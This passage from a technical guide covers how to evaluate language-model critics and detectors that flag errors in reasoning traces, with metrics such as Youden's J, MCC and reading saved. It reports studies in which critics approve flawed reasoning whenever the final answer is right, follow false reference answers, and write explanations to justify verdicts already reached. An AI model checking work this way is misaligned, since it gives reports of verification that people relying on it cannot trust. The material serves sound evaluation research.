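| Critic and test set | E, basic prompt | C, basic prompt | E, stricter prompt | C, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
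| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH subset | 14.5 | 84.2 | 18.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH subset | 58.4 | 83.0 | 66.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, *Hard2Verify* | 12.8 | 94.0 | 18.0 | 78.6 |

In the first and last rows, the new prompt had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The smallest critic located slightly more errors but rejected over 40% of the correct solutions, up from 16%. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures in the MATH subset, so the prompt must have done more there than make it stricter. The instruction to recalculate may have made it a better checker.

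Voting also sets a threshold. Suppose a critic reviews a trace five times, and each review flags 60% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones, independently of the others. With 150 wrong steps in 1,000, the results depend on how many reviews must agree before a flag counts:

| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One review only | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
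| At least 3 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| All 5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Requiring more votes raises precision but lowers recall. Combining reviews also cancels random mistakes, which is why two of the rules beat a single review on both measures. Real reviews by one critic are less independent than these. On *Hard2Verify*, taking the most common verdict from eight reviews by Qwen3-8B raised C from 78.6 to 92.1, but E only from 18.0 to 18.8. The vote removed many false alarms, which presumably varied from review to review, but it couldn't recover errors that most of the reviews missed.

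The main experiment in the study changed strictness inside the model. When a critic reviews a solution, it usually writes one paragraph per step. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's internal state at the break before a paragraph already contained a tendency to accept or reject the step. They tested this as follows:

1. They took 500 solutions with a known error and had the critic review each one 16 times.
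2. They kept the solutions for which at least one review had accepted every step and at least one had named the right error.
3. They recorded the internal state, a long list of numbers, at the break before the paragraph on the wrong step. They averaged it separately for reviews that rejected the step and reviews that accepted it.
4. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction of greater strictness. A similar comparison on 500 correct solutions gave a direction of greater leniency.
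5. During new reviews, they added a multiple of one of these directions to the internal state at every paragraph break.

On the MATH subset, the strict direction reduced the number of faulty solutions that Qwen3-8B accepted by up to 33.3%, and the lenient direction reduced the number of correct solutions that the model rejected by up to 56.5%. The effect changed smoothly with the size of the addition, as it would with a numeric threshold. These reductions are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths on the same subset, so they probably overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve.

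The reviews changed too. In one, the critic had accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. With the strict direction added, it recalculated and gave the right result, x + 59. Zhou and colleagues take the original reviews as a sign that the critic often writes its explanation to justify a verdict it has already reached. The experiment supports part of this, since changing the critic's state before it wrote the explanation changed the verdict, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect.

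Adding the strict direction to every review made the critic find more errors but also reject more correct solutions, the usual trade-off. The final method, VerifySteer, therefore first uses a small trained classifier to estimate whether the solution is correct. One version makes the critic stricter on solutions that look wrong and more lenient on those that look right, and it changes the internal state only at breaks where that state doesn't already point in the intended direction. With FARE-20B, a model trained for checking, this version raised E on *Hard2Verify* from 28.5 to 37.3 and C from 76.2 to 81.0.

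VerifySteer improved both measures because the classifier supplied information that a uniform change in strictness doesn't use. With Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, the gain was smaller, with the combined score rising from 69.9 under the stricter prompt to 72.3 under VerifySteer. A vote over four reviews reached 72.2 but needed about four times as much computation. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for the easier and harder subsets, so tuning may explain some of the 2.4-point gain.

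## Judging a detector that flags most steps

A detector that flags most steps gets a high recall almost automatically. It may be a good detector with a low threshold, or its flags may have almost nothing to do with where the errors are. Recall can't separate these two cases, and F1 often can't either. The following checks can, and they need only the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

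1. Report the flag rate, q, which is the share of all steps that the detector flags.
2. Compare its F1 with that of the flag-everything baseline, 2π / (1 + π).
3. Compare it with random flags at the same rate. On average, these have a recall of q and a precision of π.
4. Divide precision by the base rate. Random flags score 1.
5. Subtract the false-positive rate from recall. Random flags score 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.
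6. Calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels when both are written as 0s and 1s, so it is also 0 for random flags and 1 for a perfect detector.

In terms of the four counts,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The flag rate comes first because it limits how far a detector's precision can exceed the base rate. Precision equals πR/q, where π is the base rate, R is recall and q is the flag rate, so precision divided by the base rate is R/q. Since recall can't exceed 1, a detector that flags 90% of steps can be at most 1/0.90 = 1.11 times as precise as random flagging, however well it ranks the steps.

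### High recall with almost no information

Suppose 400 of 1,000 steps are wrong. A weak detector flags 95% of the wrong steps and 93% of the correct ones. A useful detector also flags 95% of the wrong steps, but only 30% of the correct ones.

| | Weak detector | Random flags at the same rate | Flag everything | Useful detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 938 | 938 | 1,000 | 560 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
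| Precision | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Precision / base rate | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Recall − false-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| MCC | 0.04 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.64 |

The weak detector's values in the first three columns are nearly identical, so its recall of 0.95 and F1 of 0.57 are less impressive than they would look on their own. Its recall is only 0.02 higher than its false-positive rate, and that difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.05 if the steps were independent, and it would be wider for steps that share traces.

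An evaluator can compare a detector with random flagging by shuffling the detector's flags many times and recalculating precision after each shuffle. Shuffling within each trace is best because every trace keeps its number of flags. Suppose one ten-step trace has eight wrong steps and another has one, and the detector flags all of the first trace and none of the second. Its pooled precision is 0.80, well above the base rate of 0.45, and its recall minus false-positive rate is 0.71. Shuffling within the traces leaves both results unchanged, because the flags distinguish the worse trace from the better one but don't distinguish wrong steps from correct ones within either trace.

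### When the measures disagree

Statisticians call recall minus false-positive rate Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a language model to judge the outputs of other models. (Balanced accuracy is the same measure rescaled as (J + 1)/2.) Their argument is about comparing two models by how often the judge flags them. If a share x of a model's steps are wrong, the share flagged will be

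Rx + F(1 − x)

so a difference between two models shrinks by a factor of R − F. With the weak detector in the table, a model with 10% wrong steps gets flags on 93.2% of its steps, and a model with 30% wrong steps gets flags on 93.6%. A gap of 20 points has become 0.4. The useful detector would show a gap of 13 points.

J and F1 can also rank detectors differently. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. The first judge flagged 196 outputs, 63 of them correctly, and the second flagged 116, 47 of them correctly. The second judge has the higher F1, at 0.47 against 0.45, but the first has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. Their MCC scores are nearly equal, at 0.43 for the first and 0.42 for the second.

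Collot and colleagues call the first judge the correct choice. They are right if the aim is to compare how often different models break the rule. But someone who has to read every flag would read 80 more with the first judge to find 16 more violations, which may or may not be worth the time.

Precision divided by the base rate π is easy to explain, but it has two weaknesses. Its maximum is 1/π, so a value of 1.7 is fairly good when half of the steps are wrong (the maximum is 2) and poor when 2% are wrong (the maximum is 50). It also ignores missed errors, so a detector that flags only one step, correctly, reaches the maximum. The ratio should therefore appear next to recall and the base rate.

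### How the density of errors sets the baseline

An F1 score means little without knowing how common errors are in the test set. The next table shows results for one detector, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, on three test sets. The middle row uses the average that Song and colleagues report for PRMBench, 2.1 wrong steps out of 13.4.

| Base rate | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the detector |
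|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.16 (PRMBench) | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

J is 0.50 in every row. A reported F1 of 0.60 would be lower than the F1 from flagging every step in the first test set, but more than twice as high as it in the second.

However, an F1 below the baseline doesn't prove that a detector is useless. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* shows this with ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. The models are well out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Experts labelled each whole response as right or wrong, and found errors in 62% to 81% of them, depending on the task and model.

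The researchers tested twelve language models as detectors on six combinations of task and responding model, which gave 72 results. They compared these with a random baseline that flags responses as often as errors occur, so its F1 equals the base rate. Of the 72 results, 61 fell below this baseline. Flagging every response is a harder baseline to beat, with an F1 between 0.77 and 0.90. Only one result exceeded it, from a later GPT-4 model checking the mathematics problems written by Llama 2.

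The strong models mostly fell short because they flagged too little. Two detectors on the fact-checking task, where 62.9% of GPT-4's 140 responses were wrong, show how misleading F1 becomes:

| | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Flag rate | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Precision / base rate | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| Recall − false-positive rate | 0.07 | −0.02 |

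The last three rows are calculated from published averages over four prompts, so they are approximate. Llama 2 beat the random baseline on F1 although its flags were no more accurate than random ones. GPT-4, checking its own responses, had an F1 far below the baseline although all its flags were correct. It raised only about six flags per prompt, and six random flags would all be correct about 6% of the time, so this task alone is weak evidence of skill. But GPT-4's precision was also above the base rate on the other two tasks.

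### ReasonDiag

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to maximise recall, combining web searches with a logic solver. They tested it on 13 long traces from the DeltaBench benchmark, which they split into 2,030 sentences. Of these, 1,171 made a checkable claim, and people labelled those sentences. Chen's team compared ReasonDiag with a much simpler method, which uses a prompt from the BIG-Bench Mistake study to get a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence. Both methods used GPT-5.

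| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Simple prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

These are averages over the 13 traces, which have between 28 and 154 checkable sentences each. A third method, which used a prompt designed for longer sections of text, had an F1 of only 0.044 on single sentences.

Chen and colleagues defend the low precision. They argue that if a detector misses an error, the user will either misunderstand the reasoning or have to search the whole trace for the error, whereas a false alarm only adds some checking within a much smaller set of sentences. Their point about missed errors is sound, but their point about false alarms depends on how much smaller the flagged set is, which can be calculated.

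Researchers who screen scientific papers for literature reviews have the same problem, and they measure it with "work saved over sampling". *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as the share of documents that the reader can skip, minus the share of relevant documents that the reader will miss. For reasoning steps this is

(1 − q) − (1 − R) = R − q

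A reader who picks steps at random has to read a share R of the steps to find a share R of the errors. With the detector, the reader reads a share q instead. The saving, R − q, equals (1 − π)(R − F), so even a perfect detector can't save more than 1 − π.

For each trace, Chen and colleagues give the number of checkable sentences and the precision and recall of both methods. In five traces, these figures and the description of the flags are enough to work out roughly how many sentences were wrong and how many each method flagged:

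| Trace | Sentences | Wrong | ReasonDiag: flags | Recall | Reading saved | Simple prompt: flags | Recall | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 10 | 130 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 56 | 30 | 43 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 70 | 4 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 154 | 7 | 130 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 13 | 132 | 14 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 57 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

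In traces 2 and 12, ReasonDiag caught every error, but its precision was below 0.1. The user would have to read about 130 sentences in each, which is not much less than the whole trace. In trace 13 its flags were worse than random, since it flagged about three quarters of the sentences but caught only half of the errors.

Trace 6 shows why the results should include the flag-everything baseline. Over half of the trace's 56 sentences are wrong, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.70. Chen and colleagues point out that ReasonDiag's F1 on this trace is higher than the simple prompt's, but at 0.71 it is only 0.01 above that baseline. The simple prompt has a higher J than ReasonDiag, 0.39 against 0.21.

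These five traces overrepresent ReasonDiag's worst results, because the counts are easiest to recover when a detector flags a large share of the sentences. The ratio of the two methods' flag counts is easier to work out, because the number of wrong sentences cancels. In the median trace, ReasonDiag flagged about twice as many sentences as the simple prompt. Its recall was higher than the simple prompt's in seven traces, the same in three and lower in three.

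The defence is stronger for someone who must find every error. In trace 12, the simple prompt found five of the seven errors with nine flags. To find the other two, the user would have to read the remaining 145 sentences without knowing how many errors were left. ReasonDiag would let the same user skip about 24 sentences. That saving is small, and the user can't know beforehand that ReasonDiag misses no errors in this trace.

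Chen and colleagues also argue that the false alarms are easier to dismiss than you would expect from their number, because many come in groups. When ReasonDiag judges a step to be wrong, it can also flag the steps that rely on it. Such propagated errors made up 44.48% of its false positives. In trace 2, two unbroken runs of flags covered 18 and 98 steps. The first run began with the claim that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference of two triangular numbers (numbers of the form 1 + 2 + … + n). The claim is true (for example, 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 − 3), but the web search found a related but not equivalent statement, which the system treated as a refutation.

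The interface shows which earlier step a flag depends on, so a user who sees that the first flag is mistaken can dismiss the whole run of flags that depend on it. If 44% of the false alarms in trace 12 could be dismissed without being read, about 75 of the 154 sentences would be left to read, and the saving would rise from 0.16 to about 0.5. This would make the tool much more useful, though still less efficient on that trace than the simple prompt. Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, which suggests that the display helps. The ratings don't measure how much reading it saves, but a trial that timed people with and without the flags would.

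Evaluators who report this saving should include negative values. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), which applies the measure to language models that screen papers, sets negative values to zero. Doing so here would hide that ReasonDiag's flags on trace 13 are worse than random ones.

### A consistency check on formation energies

In ReasonDiag, a false alarm gives a person extra reading. When a flag instead makes a model rewrite its answer, the rewrite can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

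Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, answered 528 questions about chemicals and materials. A program extracted facts from the answers and compared them with reference databases. When a fact didn't match, the program gave the model the reference value and prompted it to answer again.

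This worked well for molecular formulas, where the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. It worked less well for formation energies, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The program caught only 19% of the wrong values, so the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

To catch more errors, the researchers added a consistency check that compared several answers by the same model to the same question and flagged the value if the answers differed too much. The check ran only when the database comparison had found nothing wrong. Recall on formation energies rose from 19% to 94–95% wherever the program could extract a value, but accuracy stayed the same or got slightly worse.

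The check flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies and 94% of the correct ones. The overall flag rate (q) is a weighted average of the rates for wrong values (R) and correct values (F), so R must also be 0.94, and precision equals the base rate, as it would if the check flagged values at random. The 28% precision that Polat and colleagues report is therefore the share of Claude's values that were wrong, give or take about a point for rounding. It is close to the 31.3% error rate for all four models together.

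This is because Claude's formation energies varied from one answer to the next whether or not the original value was right. Disagreement between answers is a useful sign of error only if it is more common when the model is wrong. This was true for rare molecular formulas, where the consistency check's recall was 86%, but its precision across all formulas was still only 0.40.

The recall gain also failed to improve accuracy because the consistency check provides no reference value. The database comparison gives the model the right answer, and models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged. After a flag from the consistency check, the model could only try again, and just 46% of the regenerated answers were correct.

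Polat and colleagues prove a formula for the overall effect. Let a be the share of flagged wrong answers that a rewrite corrects, and b the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. The error rate then falls by

πRa − (1 − π)Fb

With π = 0.28 and R = F = 0.94, the two terms cancel when b is 0.39 times a. If rewriting corrected half of the wrong values (a = 0.5), spoiling just 19% of the correct ones (b = 0.19) would cancel the gain.

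When a model starts with no errors, the first term is zero and flags can only do harm. In a test on physical constants, GPT-5.5 had all 35 answers right before the correction procedure and 33 right after it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 35 to 34. These drops are too small to be statistically significant, but the researchers traced every such loss in the two models to a false alarm on a correct value.

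They also compared four detectors on a fixed set of formation energies, without any rewriting. They published precision and recall. The other columns here assume a base rate of 31.3%:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flag rate | Precision / base rate | Recall − false-positive rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
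| Language model as judge | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Semantic entropy is a variant of the consistency check that first groups repeated answers by meaning, so that two ways of writing the same value don't count as a disagreement. The plain consistency check has the highest recall of the four, and Polat and colleagues call it the strongest detector for formation energies by that measure. But it flags steps almost indiscriminately. It comes last on J and MCC, and its F1 of 0.47 is slightly below the 0.48 from flagging everything. The database comparison has an even lower F1, but it flags steps more sparingly and its flags are more informative.

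### Why detectors flag too much

Over-flagging has several causes, and most of them leave a recognisable pattern in the flags.

One possible cause is the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* tested twelve detectors and found that small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible answers raised recall by an average of 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on how the question was worded. Asking a model to detect errors, rather than to judge whether the response was valid, raised recall by 17 points. The effects differed greatly between models and were small for the strongest ones, and precision didn't change in a consistent direction. If the prompt is the cause, rewording it will move recall and the false-positive rate together and leave the difference between them much the same. One extra run with the answer options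 reversed can test this.

Propagation produces long unbroken runs of flags, as in ReasonDiag. To confirm that propagation caused a run, the evaluator can tell the detector that the first step in it is correct and repeat the test. If that step really is correct and the later flags disappear, the detector made one mistake rather than many. If the step is wrong, the rule for labelling propagated errors determines whether the later flags count as hits or false alarms.

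Formal checkers can flag valid steps because ordinary reasoning leaves out whatever the reader can fill in. "Anna is older than Ben, so Ben is younger than Anna" is valid, but a logic solver will reject it unless someone has stated that "older" and "younger" are opposites. The solver in ReasonDiag rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. When this is the cause, the false alarms fall on short, obvious steps, and adding the missing premise removes them.

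A detector may also treat a lack of evidence as evidence of an error, as ReasonDiag does when its web search finds nothing. Web pages are unlikely to cover claims about the particular numbers in a problem, so this rule is especially likely to flag them. The evaluator can count the flags that come with a source contradicting the claim and those that come with no source, and calculate precision separately for each group.

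The reference can be wrong for the purpose. In the chemistry study, a simple version of the checker flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database contained calculated ones, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. Once the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero. A mismatch like this concentrates flags on one type of claim, and nearly all the flagged values differ from the reference in the same direction.

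Finally, some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody labelled. DeltaBench's original labels leave out mistakes that a trace later corrects, which is partly why Chen and colleagues had people relabel the sentences. A sign of this is that two unrelated detectors raise the same false alarms more often than chance would explain. In that case, making the detector less strict would only discard correct detections.

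## Checking that the detector reads the reasoning and not the answer

A detector can score far above the flag-everything baseline without checking any of the steps. It can solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the one in the trace, and flag the trace if they differ. In the bakery example, the edited copy ends with 41 rolls. If the detector gets 35, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not that the error is in 48 + 12 = 66.

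When the errors in a test set change the final answer, a detector can catch them by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without checking the reasoning. This shortcut fails when bad reasoning ends in a right answer or when the problem is too hard for the detector to solve, which are the cases where checking the steps would be most useful.

Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a detector could score on their 237 physics solutions by checking only the final answer. Of these solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning, and 130 had no error. A rule that flags only the solutions with wrong answers catches 83 of the 107 faulty ones with no false alarms, which gives a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.87. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than that of any of the eight language models they tested without a reference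 answer, the best of which reached 0.844. But the rule misses all 24 solutions that have a right answer and faulty reasoning, and it can't locate any error.

### Editing the steps and the answer separately

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the critic used in CoT-Pass@k, a published metric. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if the critic also approves its reasoning, or "chain of thought".

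They took 720 correctly answered solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They kept each solution as a clean control and made four edited copies, for 3,600 traces in all. A program made the edits, and every new number was close to the one it replaced:

- An intermediate error changes one number in the middle of the solution and leaves the answer correct. Only a critic that checks the steps has a reason to reject this copy.
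- Truncation deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end. This also tests whether the critic checks the steps, but it leaves a visible break in the text.
- A wrong answer changes only the final answer. A critic can catch it by solving the problem, or by noticing that the answer doesn't match the reasoning before it.
- A consistent wrong answer replaces the correct value with the same wrong one wherever it occurs. The answer now matches the reasoning, so the critic can no longer rely on a mismatch.

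Three critics judged every trace three times, and a trace passed if more judgments approved it than rejected it. R1-distill is the critic that the metric specifies. The table shows the share of traces that didn't pass:

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control (false alarms) | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Intermediate error | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncation | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
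| Wrong answer | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

All three critics rejected traces with an intermediate error about as often as clean controls, so recall minus false-positive rate is about zero for these errors. Requiring a trace to win all three judgments doesn't help, because Qwen3.6 then rejects 19.0% of the traces with an intermediate error and 18.8% of the clean controls.

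Pooling the four edits would have hidden this. V4-Flash would have had a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.96 at a base rate of 0.80, and would have looked like a cautious but competent detector.

A critic that checked the steps should reject the consistent wrong answer at least as often as the plain one, because more of the reasoning is now wrong. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected it less often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the reasoning and the answer dominates these two critics' verdicts. That fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash, since Qwen3.6's rejection rate fell by 20 points and V4-Flash's by only 6.5. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers, probably because it had worked out the right answer itself. But it accepted 34% of those within 1% of the correct value, and only 9% of those more than double it. A critic that only compared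 answers would reject both groups equally often, so V4-Flash may also have been influenced by how plausible the number looked.

The intermediate errors may have been too mild for the critics to flag. Nobody checked by hand whether later steps used each changed number, so some edits may affect only a side calculation, which a lenient critic could reasonably ignore. The solutions are also long, with a median of at least 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in four of the five problem sets, so one wrong digit is easy to miss. But the critics missed these errors just as badly on the Portuguese school exams, where the problems are easiest and the median solution has 3,700 tokens.

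This fault also affects CoT-Pass@64. With Qwen3.6 as the critic, CoT-Pass@64 averages 19.7 points below Pass@64 for older solvers but only 4.1 points below it for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, but the metric can't show whether they do, because a critic that approves most solutions with a right answer would produce a small gap either way. Agreement between critics can't validate them either, since two critics that both follow the final answer will agree with each other.

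### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made 1,001 solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning, and checked them by hand. Their changes damage the argument more than altering one number would. For some solutions, they removed a necessary fact from the problem, so the solution relies on information the problem no longer gives. For others, they shuffled the steps or deleted an essential one. For the rest, they had a language model write a circular argument that assumes the answer.

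They also prepared two sets of 861 controls, one with valid solutions and one in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Nine reasoning models, 195 people and several process reward models then assessed the solutions. The models and people gave grades from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counts as a flag:

| Share flagged | Valid reasoning, right answer (false alarms) | Invalid reasoning, wrong answer | Invalid reasoning, right answer |
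|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models (range) | 3.4–9.5% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
| People | 16.9% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 20.7% | 93.8% | 67.8% |

The models flagged nearly every flawed solution with a wrong answer, but far fewer of those with a right answer. Of the flawed solutions with right answers, OpenAI's o1 caught 25%, GPT-5 caught 52% and Claude Fable 5 caught 83%. Newer models generally did better. The human graders flagged the two kinds of flawed solution at the most similar rates, but they assessed only grade-school problems. The models also assessed competition problems, and did worse on those. Claude Fable 5 still had higher recall and fewer false alarms than the human graders.

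A language model wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the detectors might have recognised its style. Sun and colleagues made 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and five models still flagged between 89% and almost 100% of them.

The models caught most circular arguments and did worst on missing steps. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The edited solution goes from "40 miles remain" to "25 miles between the stops" without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but accepted the solution on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction "internally". People were close to chance on missing steps too, and benchmark makers disagree about whether a gap is an error at all, so low recall on missing steps is weaker evidence of a shortcut than low recall on false statements.

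In a further experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and changed only the final answer, adding 1 to it. Between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejections, depending on the model. The models were right to reject wrong answers, but they had accepted the same flawed reasoning when the answer was correct, so the answer decided the verdict in those cases.

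Process reward models score individual steps, but Sun and colleagues suggest that one common way of labelling their training data can still make those scores depend on the final answer. A language model continues from a given step many times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A strong model can fill a gap or reorder jumbled steps as it continues, so a flawed step may get a high label. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

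### Showing or withholding the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues studied the same problem with natural errors. Their eight detectors reviewed each trace twice, once without a reference answer and once with a reference answer described as known to be correct. In the second case, the prompt warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

| Average over the eight detectors | Answer withheld | Answer shown |
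|---|---|---|
| Recall on faulty traces | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| False-positive rate | 0.345 | 0.243 |
| Precision (calculated from the averages) | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Share of first errors located exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Precision and recall both rose, but nearly all of the gain in recall came from traces with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and an error in the reasoning, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to 0.030). So there is no evidence that the reference answer helped detectors find these errors, though 24 traces are too few to show that it made them worse at it.

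Showing detectors the answer also hid differences in their skill. Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the traces with wrong answers when it could see the answer, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 (99%). But its balanced accuracy without the answer was only 0.528, barely better than chance.

Next, the researchers kept the traces unchanged but gave seven of the detectors false reference answers. When the false reference matched a trace's wrong answer, the flag rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a detector had found the exact first error without help. In 98 of these, the detector passed the trace when given a false reference that matched the trace's answer.

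When they did the reverse and gave clean traces a reference that contradicted their correct answers, the flag rate rose by 58 points. Of the new flags, 83% were on a step in the reasoning rather than on the final answer. So a flag on a specific step doesn't prove that the detector found the fault by reading that step.

A detector can reasonably rely on an answer described as correct, but a score obtained with reference answers overstates how well the detector will work without them. False reference answers also occur by accident. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

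### Standardising or removing the answer

The opposite approach is to make the answer uninformative and leave the reasoning intact. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways. The FORCE test replaces every final answer with the correct one in a standard format, and the REMOVE test deletes the lines that announce the answer. Each trace keeps its original label, so it still counts as wrong if its answer was wrong before the edit.

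They tested seven existing detectors and one of their own on traces from five language models and four sets of problems. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random wrong trace as more suspicious than a random correct one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

Most of these detectors compare ten traces for the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of error. One counts identical answers, so its AUC was exactly 50% everywhere under FORCE, where all the answers are the same. A detector based on semantic entropy also had an AUC of 50% under FORCE on MATH-500 for all five models, but between 54% and 80% under REMOVE. RACE is meant to assess the reasoning as well as the answer, but its results were erratic. On science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, its AUC was 59% under REMOVE and 24% under FORCE, where it usually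 gave correct traces higher error scores than incorrect ones.

A detector can pass either test without checking the steps. If the reasoning about the bakery ends in 41, FORCE puts "35" after it, and the detector can flag the trace from the mismatch alone. REMOVE avoids this, but the last calculation may still contain the answer, which could be why the semantic-entropy detector did better on that test.

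TRACT, the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose, had almost the same AUC under both tests in most cases, such as 77% for Gemma-3-27B on a task about tracking swapped objects. This is to be expected because TRACT discards the answer line before calculating anything. It uses signs of confused writing, such as question marks, hedging words, irregular step lengths and vocabulary that differs between traces. These can help predict a wrong answer, but TRACT never checks whether a step is correct. Zollicoffer and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. An injected error is a harder test for such a detector because changing 60 to 66 doesn't affect the hedging or step lengths.

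### A small test

An evaluator can combine these ideas by making six versions of each correct trace. In the bakery example, they differ only from step 3 onwards:

| Version | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clean control | 48 + 12 = 60 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 35 |
| B. Wrong step, right answer | 48 + 12 = 66 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 35 |
| C. Right steps, wrong answer | 48 + 12 = 60 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 41 |
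| D. Wrong step carried through | 48 + 12 = 66 | 66 − 25 = 41 | 41 |
| E. Version D, cut after the wrong step | 48 + 12 = 66 | none | none |
| F. Version A, cut at the same point | 48 + 12 = 60 | none | none |

The evaluator runs the detector on all six versions without a reference answer, and records which steps it flags. A is the control for B, C and D. F is the control for E, because a detector may flag any trace that stops early. In the next table, "yes" means that the detector flags something in that version clearly more often than in its control:

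| B | C | D | E | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | It checks the steps |
| no | yes | yes | no | It solves the problem and compares answers |
| no | yes | no | no | It checks only whether the answer matches the last step |
| yes | yes | no | no | It looks for numbers that change from one step to the next |
| no | no | no | no | Its flags don't depend on these errors |

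With 200 traces, this takes 1,200 runs, and a flag rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Real detectors will often fall between two rows. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, V4-Flash comes closest to the second row, and Qwen3.6 lies between the second and the third.

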